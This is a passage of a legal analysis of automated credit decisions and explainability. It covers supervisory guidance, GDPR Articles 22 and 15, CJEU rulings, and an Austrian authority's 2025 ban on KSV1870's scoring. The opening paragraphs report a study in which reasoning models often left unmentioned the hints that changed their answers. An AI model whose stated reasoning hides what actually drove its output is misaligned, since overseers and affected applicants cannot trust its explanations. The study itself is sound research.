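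*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models conceal what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

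Newer models have replaced both, and the questions weren't about lending, so these figures aren't an error rate for credit letters. But a lender could use the same method. It could change only the postcode in a set of applications, pick out those where the decision changed, and check whether the explanations mentioned the postcode. The lender would have to repeat the test for every other factor it was worried about.

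### What supervisors ask for when a model remains opaque

Financial supervisors mostly treat poor explainability as a risk that firms can manage. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability is a matter of degree. A rule against unexplainable models would therefore need a threshold, and one that suits a bank's technical staff might be useless to an applicant who was refused credit.

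The paper proposes that supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanation tools. It would allow exceptions for a complex model that performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and falls only slightly short of the explainability standard. A firm using such a model would have to compensate with safeguards such as human oversight, better data governance and frequent checks that the model's outputs remain consistent.

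Two of the proposals could stop a model from running. A firm might install circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected situations. Supervisors could also require banks to be ready to withdraw a high-impact model quickly once they find relevant performance flaws. Neither is triggered by a missing explanation, so a model that predicts defaults well but gives no usable reasons could keep running. The paper presents only its authors' views and doesn't bind firms or supervisors.

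The exceptions make sense only if complex models predict better than simple ones. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute questioned this in a 2023 report. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the report for the view that complex models may not always be more accurate, and they propose requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler challengers under varied conditions. If the complex model has little or no advantage, the firm loses little by choosing one it can explain.

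The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation draft in June 2026. The draft describes how firms can compensate for limited explainability by restricting a model's uses, testing it more extensively and increasing human oversight. If these controls cannot bring the risk within the firm's own tolerance, the firm considers a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. That could mean abandoning AI for the task. The FSB also suggests that credit decisions may warrant more explainability than some kinds of fraud detection because of their effect on customers.

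The draft describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business. In tests, the new model didn't consistently beat the existing non-AI one. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would process in use, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. A lender faces a harder decision when its opaque model is already in use and predicts better than any available replacement.

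The FSB did not intend its practices as an international standard or a prescriptive approach, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FSB published the final report in October, as the Bank of Japan announced in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors recommends something closer to deferral. Under its 2025 guidance, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a system should fail safely or pass the matter to a person when it cannot provide enough confidence under new or unexpected conditions. An insurer could apply this to a single unusual claim and let the system handle the rest. However, the test is still confidence in the result, and a system can assign high confidence to a result that nobody can explain.

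The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed its 2025 *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* to national insurance supervisors. EIOPA expected insurers to be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully, and to use other safeguards, such as human oversight, where they could not explain them fully. The opinion does not make a missing explanation a reason to halt a system. It interprets existing insurance law without adding new duties, and it excludes uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. It does not apply to bank lending.

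The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, gave firmer advice on choosing a model in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advised organisations to use a black-box model only after weighing the risks and establishing that additional tools could explain its results adequately. It also recommended training the staff who use those results to exercise their own judgment. An organisation that followed this advice would not start using a system it could not explain. But the guidance did not require organisations to switch off a system when its explanations failed. It was also not a statutory code, so any binding duty had to come from data protection law itself.

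US bank regulators ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, includes interpretability measures as one possible way to check that a model is sound. If a bank needs a model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use. They do not ask banks to choose a simpler model, have people review individual decisions or halt a system because an explanation is missing.

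The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law caused by poor model management, so the guidance does not protect a bank that sends inaccurate credit notices.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a handbook that called for a judgment on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day as the joint guidance, withdrew that handbook and the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

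In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to the generative systems and agents that the April guidance excluded. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and tighter limits on what a system can do by itself. It does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

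The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes a much stricter position on purchased models. Under its 2022 standards, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model, so even a model that predicts well can be ruled out. The rule concerns the firm's understanding of the whole model, so it would not necessarily apply if a well-understood model failed to produce reasons for one applicant. But it could affect many firms if other countries adopted it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

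## Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to an explanation

Financial supervisors mostly let firms decide how much opacity to tolerate, but EU data protection law gives firms less discretion. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people in every industry, and Article 15 lets a person ask how such a decision was made. Neither article states what happens to a decision that nobody can explain, and the CJEU has not yet ruled on the point.

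### The test in Article 22

Article 22(1) gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The article also lists three exceptions and the safeguards that go with them. The CJEU quotes the full text in its 2025 judgment. A controller can apply the article in five steps.

| Step | Question | Answer for the woman refused a loan online |
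|---|---|---|
| Decision | Has someone decided something about a particular person? | Yes, the lender refused her |
| Solely automated | Did software settle the outcome without real human judgment? | Yes, within seconds |
| Effect | Does the outcome have legal or similarly significant effects? | Yes, she doesn't get the loan |
| Exception | Is the automated decision necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent? | The lender would probably rely on the contract |
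| Safeguards | Can she have a person intervene, give her view and contest the decision? | The lender must make this possible |

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 doesn't apply. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the lender may not leave the decision to software.

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain automated decisions. In 2023, the CJEU held that this is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected objects. A lender therefore needs an exception before it switches on a system that makes such decisions.

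Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of automated decision-making that significantly affects a person: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals alone create no duties.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. A lender with thousands of applications a day can argue that it needs software to answer them in reasonable time, but a critic can reply that employees could make the same decisions more slowly. Consent has to be explicit, so a line in the general terms is not enough. A law that authorises automated decisions must also set out suitable measures to protect the people affected.

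When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to implement suitable measures itself. These must include at least the three rights in the last row of the table. An explanation is not among those rights and appears only in recital 71, as one of the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Case C‑634/21, decided in 2023, began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores. It would not reveal which data it had used or how much weight it gave each item, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

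On that argument, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made a decision. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It left a court in Wiesbaden to apply this test to SCHUFA, and that court later did.

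The ruling means that a credit agency can need its own exception under Article 22. It may have difficulty meeting one, because an agency often has no contract with the people it scores and hasn't asked for their consent. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might argue that it can rely on the lender's contract. Otherwise it needs a law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether Germany's rule on credit scores met that standard.

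### What the controller must explain

Three articles of the GDPR entitle people to information about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when a firm collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Both require the firm to inform people even if they don't ask. Article 15 applies when a person requests access to her data. All three require the firm, in the same words, to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

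In Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, "meaningful information about the logic involved" refers to the general logic. In Case C‑203/22, the CJEU had to decide whether the same phrase in Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to more than that.

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, identified in the judgment as CK. It refused because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

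The information the agency had given her was not much use. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the operator had just refused her a €10 contract on the basis of the agency's assessment. The Vienna court that later dealt with the case saw clear indications that this information did not match the facts.

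CK won in 2019, but winning did not get her an explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had added nothing since the judgment. CK then sued over the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over, and the expert proposed:

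- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

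The CJEU, which received the case in 2022, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The agency had to present the explanation concisely and in a form she could understand, so simply handing over a complex formula was not enough. The court cited official guidelines that advise controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision.

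The court objected to *complex* formulas. A lender using the three-factor score from the previous section could probably comply by listing the points beside the applicant's figures, because she could follow the calculation. If the score used hundreds of interacting variables, the lender would have to explain the result another way, for example with the counterfactual answer that the court suggested for credit profiles.

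How much detail this requires is still uncertain. According to the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the system used them. The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits better with the court's reference to procedure and principles, since a list of data contains neither.

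The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc explanations. CK had received a readable account of an equal weighting that apparently had little to do with her refusal. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed that there were two different results, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real one. By the same logic, a lender should not be able to comply by giving a fluent explanation that misdescribes its model. A post-hoc method that only approximates the model is harder to judge, because the CJEU did not discuss how close the approximation must be.

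CK would have trouble checking the explanation herself. She has a right to see her data and check their accuracy, but the CJEU did not entitle her to everything she would need to rerun the calculation. If the agency's explanation is plausible but wrong, she may need a regulator or court to discover the error.

### How trade secrets are handled

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

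The data protection authority or court that receives the disputed information weighs the competing interests and can order full or partial disclosure. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Authority staff have a legal duty of secrecy, so the controller can show them its formula without publishing it.

Under this procedure, CK may receive less information than the authority sees, but secrecy cannot justify telling her nothing. An agency also cannot stay silent until she proves that its secret is not genuine. However, the judgment does not require a controller to pause its system while an authority or court weighs the claim.

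### The Austrian requirement of a concrete decision

In 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, limited who can demand an explanation from a credit agency. The case went back to April 2019, when a mail-order company looked up a man's score in an agency's database. He asked the agency for his data in April 2021 and complained three months later. In January 2022 the data protection authority ordered the agency to give him the information required by Article 15(1)(h).

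The Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025. It found that the mail-order company could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments if an agency reported poor credit. Because scores were so important to the agency's customers, the court treated the man's score as an automated decision.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment on 11 June 2026 because the lower court had not established whether the company made a decision about the man, or how such a decision affected him. Without those findings, nobody could tell whether the score had strongly guided the outcome. The possibility that the company might have used the score against him was not enough, and neither was the general importance of credit scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already rejected the "mere possibility" argument in December 2025.

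CK would pass this test easily, because she could point to the operator's refusal. The man would find it harder, because he knows that the company looked him up but not what its software did next. He could send the company his own Article 15 request, since the article also covers whether automated decision-making took place. But by the time of the ruling, more than seven years had passed since the lookup, and the company may no longer have the records.

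The ruling also limits the legal effect of a loss of explainability in Austria. If an agency can no longer explain the scores it holds on five million people, Article 15(1)(h) says it must explain the logic only to those whose scores led to a concrete decision with a significant effect.

### Is an unexplained decision unlawful?

CK had a right to an explanation, and the agency broke the law by not providing one. The decision itself was not necessarily unlawful. On the stricter reading it was, because explanation is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires for a decision to be lawful. The other reading treats explanation as a separate duty.

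Supporters of the stricter reading can point to the words "at least" in Article 22(3), which leave the list of safeguards open, and to recital 71, which includes an explanation among them. Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), argued that the right to contest a decision implies a right to an explanation of it. Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), read the safeguards together with the recital and the official guidelines, and concluded that people must receive enough information to use their other rights.

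The CJEU has since accepted much of this. It held that the main purpose of the information under Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for a decision. The rest of the argument is that Article 22(1) prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, the exceptions come with safeguards, and a right to contest protects people little if nobody can tell them what to contest. But these scholars mainly debated whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and the conclusion that an unexplained decision is unlawful goes further than that.

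Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue against such a right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They note that the European Parliament had proposed including an explanation among the safeguards in Article 22 itself, but the final law mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to make it binding. They also argue that Article 15 covers only how a system works in general. The CJEU rejected this reading of Article 15 in 2025, but it based the right to an explanation on Article 15(1)(h) rather than Article 22(3), which supports those who see explanation as a duty separate from the Article 22 safeguards.

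The structure of Article 22 gives them a stronger argument. Article 22 allows an automated decision authorised by law only if that law "also lays down suitable measures", and a decision based on sensitive data, such as health data, only if suitable measures "are in place". Safeguards are therefore part of both exceptions. The exceptions for contracts and consent contain no such requirement, and Article 22(3) instead imposes safeguards as a separate duty on the controller. Since the lawmakers made safeguards a condition elsewhere in the Article, they seem to have chosen not to do so for contracts and consent.

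Timing is another reason to treat the duty to explain a decision as separate from the decision's lawfulness. A firm normally has a month to answer an Article 15 request, and a person might not make one until long after the decision. If a lender lawfully refuses someone a loan in March, it would be odd for the refusal to become unlawful in June because an employee forgot to answer the applicant's request.

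That argument works less well when the lender could never have explained its decisions. If it refuses 10,000 people a year, 50 of them ask why, and staff overlook three of the requests, it has breached its duty to three people. But if its model cannot yield reasons for anyone, all 10,000 had a right to contest that they could not properly use. Article 22(3) requires the controller to *implement* safeguards, which suggests they should be in place before the decision. The stricter reading is therefore most convincing if the condition is that the controller can explain its decisions, not that it has explained them to each person.

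The CJEU's record-keeping judgment, C‑60/22, gives only limited support to the opposing argument. The court relied partly on the lower maximum fines for missing records, whereas breaches of people's rights under Articles 12 to 22 carry the higher maximum, as do breaches of the GDPR's principles. The GDPR therefore treats a missing explanation as more serious than a missing record, although a higher fine does not by itself make a decision unlawful.

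In C‑203/22, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation, but it did not decide what happens to the decision if they don't get one, because nobody asked it to. CK wanted the Vienna court to enforce the order to explain, not to set aside the operator's refusal or stop the agency from scoring people. A lawyer who wants to argue that unexplained decisions are unlawful can cite the passage on the right to contest. An opponent can reply that the right to contest still exists even when it doesn't fully serve its purpose, and that the court went no further.

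Even the stricter reading would not have entitled CK to a phone contract, because the operator could have had an employee consider her application properly and refuse it again, this time giving reasons.

### What a data protection authority can order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives the authority the same powers whichever reading is right. It can issue warnings and reprimands, order the controller to comply with a person's request, order it to bring its processing into line with the law, limit or ban the processing, and impose fines. An order to comply with the request is the obvious response to a missing explanation, and in both Austrian cases the authority ordered the agency to provide the information. Such an order helps the person who made the request but doesn't require the controller to change or suspend the system.

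An order to bring processing into compliance can require much more, because the authority may specify how and by when. For example, the authority could let a lender keep its model but require it to introduce a reliable explanation method within three months, or to have a person review every refusal until it has one.

A processing ban under Article 58(2)(f) can be temporary or permanent. The provision does not tie a ban to any particular kind of breach, so even an authority that regards explanation as a separate duty could impose one if it was proportionate. An Austrian case about energy contracts led to a ban in 2025. However, the CJEU held in Case C‑768/21 in 2024 that an authority need not use a corrective power when it finds a breach if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the breach.

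Article 18 comes closest to providing an automatic pause. A person who disputes the accuracy of her data can require the controller to restrict its use while the controller checks it. The trigger is a dispute about the data, not a missing explanation, and someone who doesn't know which data counted against her may not know what to dispute.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the beginning of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would permit solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. It would also make the contract exception available even if a person could have made the decision. A lender that had enough employees to assess every application could then still rely on the exception.

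AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions. This fairly describes the change in tone, because the article would begin with what controllers may do instead of with a person's right. The legal change is narrower, because all three exceptions would remain and only the contract exception would become easier to use.

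In the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, the presidency circulated a first compromise on the proposal on 20 February 2026, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, this text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

The text the Council deleted in February was back in another form by April. In an explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency presented a second compromise that kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the person's right. But the accompanying recital 38 retained the Commission's point that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

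The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes its provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear from her account whether the April wording survived.

Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

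The Commission's amendment would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. It would leave the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged and would not resolve the dispute about whether they include an explanation.

Another part of the package could make explanations harder to obtain. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. A lender might then refuse or charge a rejected applicant who wants an explanation because she is thinking of suing. The February compromise would instead require the controller to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for example by showing that she offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

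### The new explanation right for borrowers

Borrowers have a further right under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), which required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Borrowers rely on the national law that implements the directive, so their rights may differ if a country implements it late. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

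If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, she can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must tell her without delay. Where relevant, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can have a person assess her case.

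This right avoids two of the difficulties with the GDPR. The article itself includes the right to an explanation, so nobody has to derive it from a recital. The assessment also only has to *involve* automated processing. If an employee reads the score, considers the file and refuses the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but the borrower can still ask for an explanation under the directive.

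The directive also places the duty on the lender. A bank that buys scores from an agency therefore needs enough information from the agency to explain its own assessment. If the agency will not provide that information, the bank can't meet its duty by sending the borrower to the agency.

Article 18 does not make an unexplained refusal void or require the lender to switch off its software. The review is a form of deferral, but it happens after the decision and only if the borrower asks. If CK's €10 a month paid only for phone service, the review would not have helped her, because the directive covers credit.

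## The Austrian energy contract case of 2025: two firms without explanations, one ban

The GDPR doesn't settle whether an automated decision becomes unlawful when the controller fails to explain it. A decision of 25 September 2025 by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), comes close to a controlled comparison on this point. Two firms played a part in refusing the same man an energy contract because of the same score, and neither explained the refusal properly. He asked the authority to ban both from making such decisions automatically, but it banned only one.

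### A welcome and a refusal

In January 2023 the man hired a service company to sign electricity and gas contracts for him. On 17 October the company applied on his behalf to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier. According to the news site PPC Land, the supplier's system sent a welcome email at 13:29 and a refusal at 13:30. The supplier gave his creditworthiness as the reason and referred him to KSV1870, a credit agency, for questions.

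The supplier's software had looked up his "RiskIndicator", a score that KSV1870 calculates automatically from its database. A higher score is worse. His was 403, which stood for a 3.53% probability of a payment problem within 12 months. The supplier refused him the contract, and a later letter from it suggested that its system refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

He signed with a competitor on less favourable terms. In January 2024, after he objected, Unsere Wasserkraft offered him a different tariff, but he no longer needed it.

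The man had written that he would sue to have any wrong or incomplete data corrected. KSV1870 treated this as a request for correction, checked the score manually and lowered it to 337, or a probability of 1.98%. He would have passed the supplier's threshold easily with that score, but it came in March 2024, five months after the refusal.

### What the two firms told him

The man asked both firms for an explanation. KSV1870 sent him a list of variables that could enter the score and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial because no other kind of effect is possible. KSV1870 did give the direction of the effect for a few variables, such as payment problems and property ownership, but any applicant could have guessed that unpaid bills hurt a score and owning a house helps it. The man still couldn't tell whether his data were correct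 or how much different data would have changed the result.

Some of the agency's answers also contradicted each other. It told him it had sent the supplier a "PersonenProfil E-Commerce" but did not say what that was. It later told the authority it had sent everything on three pages of his file, including debt collection cases and bank details.

KSV1870 argued that its calculation method was a trade secret and that its score was only a recommendation. On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the CJEU's ruling in C‑203/22, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the credit agencies' trade association that a general description would probably no longer be enough. It said that an explanation had to address the person's own case and that agencies that failed to give one risked a fine. The authority also asked KSV1870 whether it wanted to add to its submissions. KSV1870 replied on 31 March that the CJEU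 case was different and that it had already described its logic precisely.

Unsere Wasserkraft explained even less. It told the man that it had refused him for insufficient creditworthiness, based on KSV1870's score, and referred him to the agency's information about the variables. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply because he had found another supplier and so had suffered no significant harm.

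### Why only the supplier could automate its decisions

The authority found that both firms had made automated decisions. No employee of the supplier could have checked the application, queried the database, made a decision and written an email within a minute. The refusal also affected the man significantly, because he had to spend time and money finding another contract, which was worse. Under the CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores, KSV1870 had also made a decision, because the supplier relied on its score. The agency objected that it had calculated the score before that ruling, but the authority answered that the CJEU's interpretation of EU law also applies to earlier events.

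Each firm therefore needed an exception to the prohibition in Article 22. Neither had the man's consent, and the authority found no law that authorised the decisions. KSV1870 had relied on section 152 of Austria's Trade Code, which covers credit agencies, but that section doesn't permit automated decisions. The remaining exception was for decisions necessary for a contract.

The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority accepted that a sensible business checks customers' credit before it supplies them. It then took the lower number of applications and assumed that an employee would need half an hour for each, an estimate it deliberately kept low:

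6,000 applications × 0.5 hours = 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees

The authority thought it unreasonable to expect a firm to employ that many people only to check new applications. It also considered having new customers first prove themselves by paying in advance, but expected this to make the supplier less competitive. It concluded that the automated check was necessary and the refusal lawful.

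KSV1870 could not use this argument because it had no contract with the man and had never intended to make one. The authority considered only a contract between the man and KSV1870, not the one he had wanted with the supplier. Because no exception applied, KSV1870 had broken the law by calculating the score and sending it to the supplier.

### The orders

| | KSV1870 | Unsere Wasserkraft |
|---|---|---|
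| Part in the refusal | Calculated the score | Refused the contract |
| Duty to explain | Breached | Breached |
| Exception to Article 22 | None | Necessity for a contract |
| Ban | Yes, with immediate effect (point 4) | No (point 5) |
| Order to explain | Within four weeks (point 6) | Within four weeks (point 7) |

Under point 6, KSV1870 must disclose which of the man's data it uses and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score. It must also describe, in terms an average person can understand, how each input affects the result and what the score can mean for a contract.

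Under point 7, the supplier must meet the same requirements, but it bought the score and may not know how KSV1870 calculates it. If KSV1870 won't help, the supplier cannot comply, yet the decision does not prohibit it from automatically refusing the next applicant.

### What the ban rested on

The authority justified the ban in two sentences, in section D.5 of the decision. It cited its power under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR and said the ban was necessary to stop further unlawful processing of the man's data. It had already found the processing unlawful in section D.1.4, before it examined any of the explanations, because KSV1870 could not rely on the exceptions for a contract, a statute or the man's consent. Even a complete explanation would not have made the processing lawful.

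In section D.3, the authority held that the supplier could lawfully automate its decisions but had to explain them, and that it had failed to do so. In section D.6, it rejected the request for a ban because the processing was lawful. It therefore considered the unexplained refusal lawful, treating explanation as a separate duty rather than a condition of lawfulness.

The two firms' explanations were not equally poor, which makes the comparison imperfect but strengthens the conclusion. KSV1870 disclosed a little about its score and the supplier disclosed almost nothing, so if poor explanations had been the reason for the ban, the supplier would have been the more likely target.

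Article 58(2)(f) would still have allowed a ban because of a missing explanation. The authority could have considered a temporary ban on the supplier's automated refusals until the supplier could explain them, but it stopped its analysis once it had found the refusals lawful.

### Was automation necessary?

A critic could object that the figure of 18 employees reflects the supplier's size more than the necessity of automation. A supplier with 600 applications a month would need fewer than two employees, although the work for each applicant would be the same. If two employees are a reasonable expense but 18 are not, only large firms are allowed to automate. A better test would compare the cost of half an hour's work with the value of a new customer, which the authority didn't do.

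The calculation also assumes that employees would check everyone, although few people want a human to review their acceptance. If one applicant in ten scored 400 or more, the software could accept the other 5,400 and pass 600 to employees. Reviewing those 600 would take 300 hours a month, the work of about two people. The supplier could also ask for advance payment only from the people it would otherwise refuse, which would hardly deter the rest. The authority considered neither option.

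The supplier could reply that its refusal rate is higher, or that its employees would have little information besides the same score. The Commission's proposal to loosen the contract exception would also largely remove the objection.

KSV1870 could argue that if the supplier needs an automated credit check, and the check consists of looking up a score, someone has to be allowed to calculate that score. The authority accepted the supplier's need for the check but prohibited KSV1870 from providing it for this man without his consent. In practice, the supplier might have to ask applicants to consent to the scoring, or assess their credit with its own data.

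### Could he really contest the refusal?

The objection about safeguards is stronger. The authority found that Unsere Wasserkraft had respected the man's rights under Article 22(3), because he could present his case and then received an offer of another tariff. He argued that the rights came too late if he could use them only after a refusal. The authority reasonably replied that hardly anyone would want to contest a decision in their favour.

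However, the authority found that KSV1870's superficial answer had left the man unable to put forward his view effectively or make useful counterarguments. The supplier had told him even less. It is hard to see how he could effectively contest the supplier's refusal, which depended entirely on the same unexplained score, and the authority didn't address this.

The man's best argument was that his score was too high, but KSV1870 had not yet corrected it when the supplier offered him the other tariff in January. Anyone who reviewed his application then would still have seen 403. With a usable explanation, he might have found the problem sooner and got the contract he had applied for. The offer came 12 weeks after the refusal, though the supplier may not be to blame for all of that delay, because the man did not ask it for his data until 15 December.

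A court that adopted the stricter reading of Article 22 could find the supplier's refusal unlawful on these facts. The authority's decision is therefore good evidence of how one regulator applies the law, but its reasoning does little to answer that reading.

### How far the ban reaches

The ban in point 4 protects only the man who complained. It stops KSV1870 from calculating his score only if someone uses the score for an automated decision and he hasn't consented. KSV1870 may still calculate a score for him if the company requesting it has an employee who really makes the decision. The blog datenschutz notizen describes these limits correctly. PPC Land wrote that the ban prevents KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions "without explicit individual consent", which sounds as if it protects everyone in the agency's database.

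The authority's reasoning would apply to many other people, since KSV1870 would lack an exception for anyone with whom it has no contract and whose consent it hasn't obtained. But they would have to complain themselves, or the authority would have to open its own investigation. The Datenschutzbehörde's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), lists a case from May 2025 in which the authority restricted extensive video surveillance around cash desks after such an investigation.

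### Did KSV1870 have to stop?

Both firms had four weeks to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. A timely and admissible appeal normally suspends the contested orders while the court considers the case, but the authority can prevent this in the orders or in a separate decision. Point 4 imposes the ban "with immediate effect", but none of the orders expressly rules out suspension on appeal. If KSV1870 appealed in time, it could therefore probably continue to score the man as before. An appeal against the orders to explain would also delay the explanations.

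The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represented the man, said the day after the decision that it was not final and that noyb expected the firms to appeal. No appeal outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is uncertain whether the ban took effect.

On appeal, the man would be in a better position than many others because he can meet the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's requirement of a concrete decision by pointing to a refusal, a threshold and a worse contract. The CJEU may also address the agency's role further. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reported that a court had referred a case on automated credit checks under Article 22 to the CJEU.

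### The court order to explain a credit score

According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025, before the authority's decision, that KSV1870 had to explain the scoring procedures it had actually applied. This may be a mistaken account of an earlier ruling. A more detailed PPC Land article describes a judgment of 28 May 2025 (W108 2230691-1) with much the same content, but does not name the agency. It is therefore unclear whether the court ever ruled against KSV1870 on this point.

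The May judgment ended a dispute that began with a complaint in December 2018. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed it had no specific scoring data on the complainant. During the court case, it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores indicating his very good creditworthiness in 2016 and 2018. The agency also claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, did not give the court the information it wanted to protect. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring and its purposes for using the data, after which the complainant could have the order enforced.

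The complainant waited more than six years for an order to explain, and the agency did not have to stop scoring people. He might find it harder to win today, because someone with very good scores may be unable to show that they led to a harmful decision.

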